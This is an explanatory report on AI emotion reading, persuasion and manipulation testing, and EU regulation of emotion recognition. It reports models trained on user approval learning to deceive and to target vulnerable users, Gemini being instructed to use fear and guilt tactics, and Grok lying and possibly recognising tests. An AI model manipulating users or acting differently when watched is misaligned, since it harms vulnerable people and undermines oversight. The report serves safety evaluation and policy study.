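### Learning whom to manipulate

A persuader gains little from reading individuals when most people respond to the same appeal, but gains more when a tactic works on a few people and puts off everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) showed how a model can learn to target those few people without anyone intending it.

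Researchers trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

A made-up example shows why identifying vulnerable users matters. Suppose a manipulative reply gains ten extra points of approval from a vulnerable user and loses one point with anyone else. If a model sends it to 100 users, two of them vulnerable, it gains 20 points and loses 98, so training will discourage the reply. If the model can identify those two and sends the reply only to them, it gains 20 points and loses none, so training will reward it. A safety test that used only typical users would miss the behaviour.

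This is the strongest reason to think that better emotion prediction could make AI more manipulative. The tactic's average effect is negative, but its effects vary enormously between people, so σ is large. However, the model has to detect vulnerability to a tactic, and someone's emotions may reveal only part of that. The users were simulated, and real ones may be harder to sort.

The scoring model in the 2025 political study provides some later evidence from real people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on changes in opinion rather than approval, but it similarly rewarded influence, however that influence worked. It made open models more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for false claims, and they were probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

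### Empathy and care

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologist C. Daryl Cameron and the doctoral student Joshua Wenger discuss experiments in which people rated empathetic responses from AI as higher in quality than those from humans, but preferred a human when they could choose who would respond to them. The AI responses made people feel more heard and cared for, and even trained crisis responders usually scored lower than AI.

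Cameron and Wenger call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". One possible explanation is that a human's empathy takes effort and so shows that the other person matters. However, people rated the AI as having put more effort into its responses, which complicates this explanation. People who often used AI were no more likely to choose its empathy.

This preference limits how much influence a chatbot can gain from emotional skill, because it can't comfort or manipulate someone who talks to a friend instead. The preference protects people less when they don't know whether they are talking to an AI. In the study of expert persuaders, nobody told participants whether their partner was human. It also protects users of companion apps less, because they have already chosen to talk to an AI.

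The same skill can also help people. The selection formula applies equally to a chatbot that chooses the most comforting of ten replies, or the one most likely to persuade someone to see a doctor. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that AI companions can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. Poor emotional understanding can also do harm. Another study that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that companion apps often responded inadequately when users disclosed a mental health crisis.

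How a system uses an accurate reading of a user's emotions depends on what its developer rewards. Flourish, which made no manipulative appeals in 200 goodbyes, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium add-ons at the time of the audit. The other five apps sold them, and three also showed advertisements, so their owners had more to gain from longer conversations. Six apps are too few to prove that the business model made the difference, but Flourish shows that a companion can respond warmly to a goodbye and let the user leave.

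Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. But at those times, nobody else is around to notice if an app is using a person's loneliness to keep them talking.

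## How to test AI systems for deceptive influence on emotions

An emotional intelligence exam reveals very little about whether a chatbot could exploit a lonely user. A model earns points for knowing that Alfonso feels relief, or that Michael should talk to his boss. The exam doesn't test whether the model would use that knowledge against someone, or whether the attempt would work, so a helpful model and a manipulative one could both get full marks.

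A low score isn't reassuring either, because a model could misjudge Alfonso's feelings completely and still use a line that works on almost everyone. A companion chatbot kept people talking by promising one more thing before they left, without knowing anything about their feelings, and o3 persuaded people while rarely asking what they wanted.

### Willingness, ability and effect

A test of an AI model's willingness to manipulate people can't replace a test of its ability to do so. Willingness is how often the model attempts manipulation, with or without instructions. Ability is how much those attempts can change people's feelings, beliefs or choices. A model that never manipulates anyone unprompted may be very good at it when a scammer writes its instructions. The effect on real people also depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and how often.

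*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how willing AI models are to try to persuade people. In August 2025, models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on almost every controversial or conspiratorial topic. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. That rate was later almost zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it rose for Gemini. These figures count attempts, so they can't show whether anyone would have changed their mind.

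### Google DeepMind's studies with people

The most thorough test by a developer measured both attempts at manipulation and their results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their views on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to the model for at least five turns.

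The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning the person over to a policy. In one version, its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. In the other, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The study's raw counts show how many people who began on the opposite side switched:

| Topic | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
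|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Participants also made choices that seemed to involve real money. In the finance study, 52% of participants who read cards invested a bonus in their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked to the two versions of the model. The model had no significant effect on donations to political causes or spending on supplements.

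Telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy conversations, but made no significant difference to how many people switched sides. The same instruction did make a significant difference in the health study. A developer therefore can't estimate a model's effect by counting its tactics, or assume that a result about policy applies to health. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure.

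Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change in people's views and behaviour. This doesn't prove that they backfire, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Maligning a group of people and casting doubt on sources such as the news were associated with more belief change.

The study can't show how much of the switching was due to manipulation, since people may also have responded to good arguments. A comparison with an openly persuasive chatbot would have helped, but both versions had a hidden goal. The study mainly measured beliefs and choices rather than feelings, and the researchers didn't vary what the model knew about anyone's emotions.

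Google DeepMind uses studies like these to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets that level at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably add to harm on a severe scale. DeepMind doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial, and it calls the definition exploratory. The April 2026 version added lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

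Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold before the larger study came out. DeepMind tested 610 people in Britain, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures. It did not do significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it used manipulative tactics more often. DeepMind concluded that the model was not close to the threshold.

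The study found no significant difference between the two models, but this is weak evidence that they were equally persuasive. With 421 people talking to each model, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more in an outcome near 50%. Gemini 3 Pro could have been several points more effective without producing a significant difference.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, included persuasion among the four risks it tracked. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through limits on political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

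A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI dropped persuasion even from the list of risks it is still researching. His objection seems right with regard to testing, because usage rules don't require anyone to measure how persuasive a model is before its release, and investigators can only find misuse that has already begun.

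xAI does test for manipulation, but with a game between two models. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 had 15 turns to make a small, older Grok model say a codeword. It lost if it used the word itself or if the other model guessed it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, compared with 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities did not pose a significant risk.

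That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can fail to influence a machine and still influence people, as o3 did in the policy game when it had no information about its targets. xAI's tests of whether models are willing to lie are more informative. On a test that gave the models an incentive to lie, Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases, down from 43% for Grok 4. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. xAI's audit found that Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested about 9% of the time, and xAI could not rule out that it sometimes noticed without saying so.

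### What the EU code asks for

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models and lists four risks that developers must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at the public on a large scale or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

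In some ways the code is stricter than current practice. Developers must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators, and they must ensure that their results hold beyond the test itself. It would be hard to show that results from a codeword game between two models meet that last requirement.

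But the code calls for developers to assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" seems to let them skip the effects on people. It lists both human studies and simulations as acceptable methods. Like DeepMind's threshold, its definition of manipulation covers beliefs and behaviour but doesn't mention feelings. A chatbot that left many users feeling guilty or afraid without changing what they believed or did might not count as manipulative.

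### When a model plays the user

Having one language model play the user and another grade the conversation is faster and cheaper than a study with thousands of people, but all three models, including the one being tested, may be wrong in the same way. Suppose they have all learned from their training text that frightened people give in. The tested model writes a frightening message, the second model plays a user who gives in, and the third grades the message as effective, when real people might have become angry and left.

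A model's predictions can agree closely with a simulated user's reactions but much less closely with real people's, because the model and the simulated user can share a mistaken belief. Suppose that 20% of the variation in the model's predictions about different messages reflects how people really react, 60% reflects the shared mistaken belief, and 20% is noise. If the simulated user's reactions have the same make-up, with separate noise, the two will correlate at 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80. The model's predictions will correlate with real people's reactions at only √0.20, or about 0.45.

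Running more simulated users would average out the noise but would not correct the shared mistake. Using another company's model should help if it makes different mistakes, but the six models tested on the emotional intelligence exams tended to get the same questions wrong. A simulated user may also express what observers would expect someone to feel, which is the same problem that consensus labels have.

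Simulations can produce very different results from conversations with people. When Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind had a model play the participants in policy conversations, 64.5% of Gemini's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had instructions to manipulate, and 22.3% did when it had only a hidden goal. Both figures are more than twice those with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently, but they could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no real person was involved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulating participants.

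The researchers also used a model as a grader. It identified manipulative tactics with 95% accuracy in clear cases, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. On a small sample of those cases, experts agreed slightly more with the model (0.15) than with ordinary raters (−0.05), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Both scores are close to chance, so people barely agree on what counts as a manipulative tactic.

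Grading emotional effects is even harder because the text doesn't show how the person felt. A grader can see that a chatbot told someone she would regret leaving, but not whether she felt guilty or dismissed the remark. Simulations are a cheap way to find out what a model will say, including under instructions too harsh to try on people, but to estimate how people will feel, a developer has to ask them.

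### An experiment that isolates emotion prediction

A better test would separately vary a system's goal and the information it has about people's feelings. Suppose each participant receives a £4 bonus and has a 10% chance of losing £3 of it. For £1, they can buy a plan that covers the loss. The plan is poor value, since the average loss without it is 30p, but a worried person might buy it anyway.

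Participants discuss the decision with a chatbot that always recommends the plan. The chatbot receives a transcript of what they say and, after each turn, an emotion reading from software that analyses their voice. Half of the participants have a chatbot that receives their own readings, while the rest have one that receives readings from the same points in someone else's earlier conversation. All the chatbots have the same instructions to adapt to the readings.

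The second factor is the chatbot's aims. An honest chatbot explains at the start that its job is to recommend the plan, and it uses only true statements. A misleading one introduces itself as a neutral adviser and exaggerates the chance of a loss. The researchers measure four outcomes:

- **Feeling:** how worried participants say they are, before and after the conversation.
- **Belief:** what they think the chance of a loss is, when the correct answer is 10%.
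- **Choice:** whether they spend £1 of their bonus on the plan.
- **Endorsement:** whether they would make the same choice again, and think the chatbot influenced them fairly, once they know its aims and what it knew about them.

Suppose these are the percentages of people who buy the plan (the figures are invented):

| | Someone else's reading | Participant's own reading |
|---|---|---|
| Honest chatbot | 30% | 33% |
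| Misleading chatbot | 40% | 48% |

The difference between 40% and 48% shows how much accurate emotion prediction adds to deceptive influence. Both groups face the same misleading chatbot, with the same instructions and amount of data, and only the accuracy of the readings differs. Accurate readings add 8 percentage points for the misleading chatbot and 3 for the honest one, so they help deception 5 points more than honest persuasion. Comparing 48% with 30% would mix the effect of the readings with the effect of the lies.

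A wrong reading might make the chatbot worse at selling the plan than no reading at all, which would exaggerate the benefit of accurate readings. A smaller group whose chatbot gets no reading would show whether this happens. The chatbot can also infer emotions from the transcript, so the experiment measures only what the voice readings add to the words. As a pilot, the researchers could give participants' private ratings of their own worry to the chatbot. If even those ratings don't help it sell the plan, better software for reading worry from voices is unlikely to help.

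The other outcomes help distinguish manipulation from useful advice. If accurate readings lead people to buy the plan and they still endorse the purchase afterwards, the chatbot may have addressed a worry they already had. If the readings also make people more afraid and less accurate about the risk, and many of them want their £1 back, manipulation is the better explanation. Some people will defend a bad choice to avoid feeling foolish, so the researchers should compare endorsement between groups instead of relying on each person's answer.

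This experiment tests the chatbot's ability to mislead people, because the researchers tell it what to do. To test its willingness, they could tell it only to sell as many plans as possible and count how often it misleads people. Neither version would show how often companies give chatbots such goals or what happens over months of use, which would require monitoring after release.

### How many people, and what to tell them

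The number of participants needed depends mainly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two purchase rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting the 8-point gain for the misleading chatbot would take about 600 people per group. Detecting the 5-point difference between the two gains would take about 2,900 per group, because that difference combines the noise from all four groups. The total would be about 11,500 people, more than took part in all nine DeepMind studies combined.

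Real effects may be smaller. In DeepMind's finance study, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of people who invested their bonus by only 2.4 percentage points. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 6,400 people per group, but the study had about 1,145.

Researchers could use fewer participants by giving each one several rounds with the same chatbot, some with their own readings and some with another person's. If participants' choices in two rounds correlate at 0.5, comparing people with themselves takes roughly a quarter as many participants as comparing separate groups. Worry from one round could carry over into the next, so the researchers should randomise the order and check whether the first rounds alone show the same pattern.

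The experiment deliberately misleads people and may frighten them, so it needs approval from an independent ethics committee. The researchers should tell participants in the consent form that some chatbots will make false claims and some will receive information about the participant's emotions, but not which ones. This warning may make people more sceptical and shrink the effect, but without it they can't meaningfully consent.

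Akbulut and colleagues kept the risk low by using invented funds and supplements. Afterwards, they explained the deception in a video and in writing, then gave participants a compulsory quiz. The insurance experiment should also limit false claims to the game, so nobody leaves with a mistaken belief about their health or savings. Participants should be able to stop at any time without losing pay, have their voice recordings deleted, and get back any money they lost or spent on the plan.

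The hardest ethical problem is whom to include. It would be wrong to frighten people with anxiety disorders for a study, but they may be the ones a manipulative chatbot affects most. A model that targets only vulnerable users, like those in Williams and Carroll's simulations, could look harmless when results are averaged across healthy volunteers. Researchers can at least check whether the effect grows with participants' usual level of anxiety. If it rises steeply even among mildly anxious people, developers shouldn't treat a small average effect as evidence that the system is safe for everyone.

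## Should the law treat emotion reading as unreliable or as dangerous?

Some people want the law to restrict emotion reading because it doesn't work, and an employer or police officer who relies on it can misjudge someone. Others want it restricted because it might work. An accurate reading exposes a feeling that the person may have wanted to keep private, and somebody can exploit it.

Suppose a company screens 1,000 employees to find out who resents their manager, and 100 of them do. If the software is as weak as the scowl detector described earlier, it correctly flags 35 of the resentful employees and wrongly flags 90 others. Much better software might correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9. With the better software, 81 fewer people are wrongly flagged, but the employer learns the real feelings of 55 more. Greater accuracy therefore weakens the argument for regulating emotion reading as unreliable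 and strengthens the argument for regulating it as dangerous.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes both arguments in Recital 44. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, and lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three failings that Barrett and colleagues identified in 2019. It also describes the systems as intrusive and expresses concern about their use by employers and schools because of the power those institutions have over workers and students.

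Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Biometric data is personal data, such as an image of someone's face, that comes from technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Merely detecting an expression doesn't count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) give the example of a broadcaster that tracks how often its news presenters smile. Inferring from those smiles that the presenters were happy would be emotion recognition.

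Four of the Act's rules matter most here:

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | No inferring of emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Ban on manipulation | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | February 2025 |
| Disclosure | Organisations must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them | August 2026 |
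| High-risk duties | Developers must deal with risks such as bias and poor accuracy | December 2027 |

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement a year after the Act's bans took effect.

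The disclosure duty in Article 50 applies whether the software analyses people live or from a recording. Fines for breaching it can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. But an organisation doesn't have to explain why it uses the system, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A caller might learn that software is analysing her voice without learning that the company uses the result to decide whether to offer her a discount.

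The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Developers also have a reason to release systems before then, because the duties will apply to those systems only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but it did not change the definition of emotion recognition, the workplace ban or the disclosure duty.

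The Act also doesn't specify what developers should measure accuracy against, so a high score on posed photographs might be enough. The delayed standards could close this loophole by requiring developers to compare their systems' results with people's reports of their own emotions.

### One employee, on video and in writing

Imagine Nadia loses a promotion to a colleague. On a video call, she smiles and congratulates him. Afterwards, she writes to a friend on the company's messaging system that this is the third time in two years and she has stopped expecting anything else.

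An employer's face-analysis program might report that a worker is happy, while a language model that reads her messages might report that she feels bitter and may leave. The face program is probably wrong and the language model is probably right, but the workplace ban seems to apply only to the face program.

| What the software analyses | Does the workplace ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Nadia's face and voice on the call | Yes |
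| The rhythm of her typing | Yes |
| The words of her messages | No, according to the Commission's guidelines |
| A written transcript of the call | Unclear, but probably not |

Article 5 bans using AI to infer a person's emotions at work or in education. It doesn't mention biometric data, so the ban could include reading Nadia's messages. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited uses interpret the ban in line with the definition in Article 3. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists emotions inferred from written text among the examples that fall outside the ban. The guidelines do treat typing patterns as biometric, as HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports, so the employer can't infer Nadia's emotions from how she types, though it may be able to infer them from what she writes. The guidelines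 aren't binding, and a court could still read the ban more broadly.

The disclosure duty has the same gap, and its wording is less open to dispute because it applies to "emotion recognition systems" as Article 3 defines them. This rule would not require an employer to tell Nadia that it had used a language model to infer her feelings from her messages.

This is awkward because language models have performed best on text. Even there, the emotions they assign to posts often differ from those the writers report, so Nadia's employer could easily mistake a sarcastic message for a sincere one.

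Other rules would give Nadia some protection. EU data protection law applies to her messages. The Act's high-risk list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour or helps decide on promotions and dismissals, whatever data it uses. If the employer's tool does any of this, the high-risk duties should apply from December 2027. These would regulate the tool rather than prohibit it as the emotion ban would have done.

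There are reasonable arguments for leaving text out. People choose their words more deliberately than they control their faces, so analysing a message may intrude less than analysing an expression. A ban that covered all text would also be hard to apply, because any good chatbot detects when a user is upset. Nadia might want a writing assistant to warn her that an email sounds angry.

But these arguments don't justify letting her employer keep a record of her moods. A better rule would depend on what the software is for. It could ban employers from using AI to assess the emotions of identifiable workers, whatever kind of data the AI uses, and still let a worker get feedback on her own writing.

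### Customers, suspects and companion apps

The Act's treatment of emotion recognition also depends heavily on where the technology is used. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*, written shortly before the Act's adoption, noted that lawmakers doubted the science but limited the ban to work and education. It is hard to see why a technology too unreliable for an office would be reliable enough for a shop.

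A call centre cannot legally use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but it can track its customers' during the same calls. The difference in power partly explains this distinction. A customer can usually hang up and go elsewhere, while an employee who objects risks her job.

That explanation doesn't work for the police. The Commission's draft guidelines describe body-worn cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" to predict whether someone will fight. The draft classifies these cameras as high-risk, not prohibited, although someone facing a police officer is less free to leave than most employees are. The duty to disclose emotion recognition also has an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. A camera could therefore wrongly flag a frightened person as aggressive without her learning that it had assessed her.

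Companion apps that use only text are regulated more lightly. According to the draft guidelines, language-based companions aren't specifically high-risk, though one that inferred emotions from voice or video calls could be. The provider must still make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't have to tell them that the AI is estimating how lonely they are.

The ban on manipulation could fill part of this gap because it applies to text as well as biometric data. According to Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI practices* (2023), the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

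Those conditions leave a lot of unwelcome behaviour outside the ban. The chatbot in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment delayed people's goodbyes by a minute or so, which is hardly significant harm, though the same tactic every night for a year might be. The ban also probably wouldn't cover an app that makes users feel guilty without changing what they do. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, but it isn't clear that a lonely adult would qualify.

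Regulators would also struggle to prove what a user would otherwise have decided. Experiments could help, because the ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals. In the invented insurance example, a regulator could show that accurate emotion readings produced about eight extra sales per 100 customers, without knowing which customers would otherwise have refused.

### Company withdrawals and other laws

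Some companies gave up emotion recognition before any law required it. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the emotion-inference feature of its Azure Face service. It cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. It made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

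HireVue, whose software assesses recorded job interviews, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The company had found that visual analysis added little to its analysis of their words, which it continued. The change addressed the complaint that faces are unreliable, but not applicants' objections to being judged by software.

Laws outside the EU also differ in what they restrict. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* notes that New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code took effect on 3 November 2025. The code generally prohibits organisations from using biometrics to infer people's emotions, with some exceptions, and isn't limited to work and education. But because it covers only biometric information, it also doesn't cover inferring emotions from text.

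By contrast, New York law has required companion apps since November 2025 to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts, and to refer those users to crisis services. The apps must therefore monitor what users write for signs of their state of mind, a form of emotion reading that the EU's emotion rules mostly don't cover.

### Which rules would survive proof that it works?

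If researchers proved that software could reliably read an employee's feelings from her face, the scientific doubts in Recital 44 would no longer support the workplace ban, but the argument about power would become stronger. A manager could find out which employees were too frightened to refuse unpaid overtime. This seems reason enough to keep the ban whether or not the technology works.

The ban on manipulation would also remain, because it has never depended on how well a system reads people. The disclosure duty would matter more, since people would have more to lose by not knowing. The accuracy requirements for high-risk systems would still be useful, but an accurate system would meet them easily and could still do harm.

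Campaigners who rely mainly on the technology's failures could therefore lose the argument if it improves. EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, advised the Dutch data protection authority on how to interpret the workplace ban. Biometric Update's *EPIC emotion recognition tech violates EU fundamental rights* reports that the group wanted emotion recognition defined broadly and the medical and safety exceptions removed or kept narrow. EPIC cited a "complete lack of scientific evidence that these systems work". This is an overstatement, since studies have found a weak link between expressions and feelings. EPIC's other argument, that the systems violate fundamental rights, would hold up better against new evidence.

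The medical and safety exceptions make most sense if the technology works. A therapist might want to know that a patient who says little is becoming distressed, and Recital 44 mentions therapeutic uses. But a false reading could lead to the wrong treatment, so it would be odd to exempt a medical tool from the ban without good evidence that it is accurate for the patients who will use it. Some popular safety uses, such as warning drowsy drivers, don't need an exception because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

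The case for allowing emotion reading is strongest when the person being read controls the result. Someone who struggles to notice her own stress might want a watch that alerts her to it. The Commission's draft would classify such a watch as high-risk even if nobody else saw the readings, and heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicts that the wearables industry will object. The draft is not binding, and the final guidelines should arrive before the high-risk duties apply, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). An exemption for readings that stay on the wearer's device would be reasonable, provided the maker didn't overstate their accuracy.

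Accessibility tools are harder to judge when they read other people's emotions. A blind employee might want glasses that tell her how colleagues are reacting in a meeting, which sighted employees can see for themselves. Her colleagues may not want software assessing their emotions. The glasses might also be illegal at work, because Article 5 has no separate exception for accessibility. Glasses that told her only that a colleague was smiling or had looked away, and let her interpret it, would avoid the ban and be right more often.
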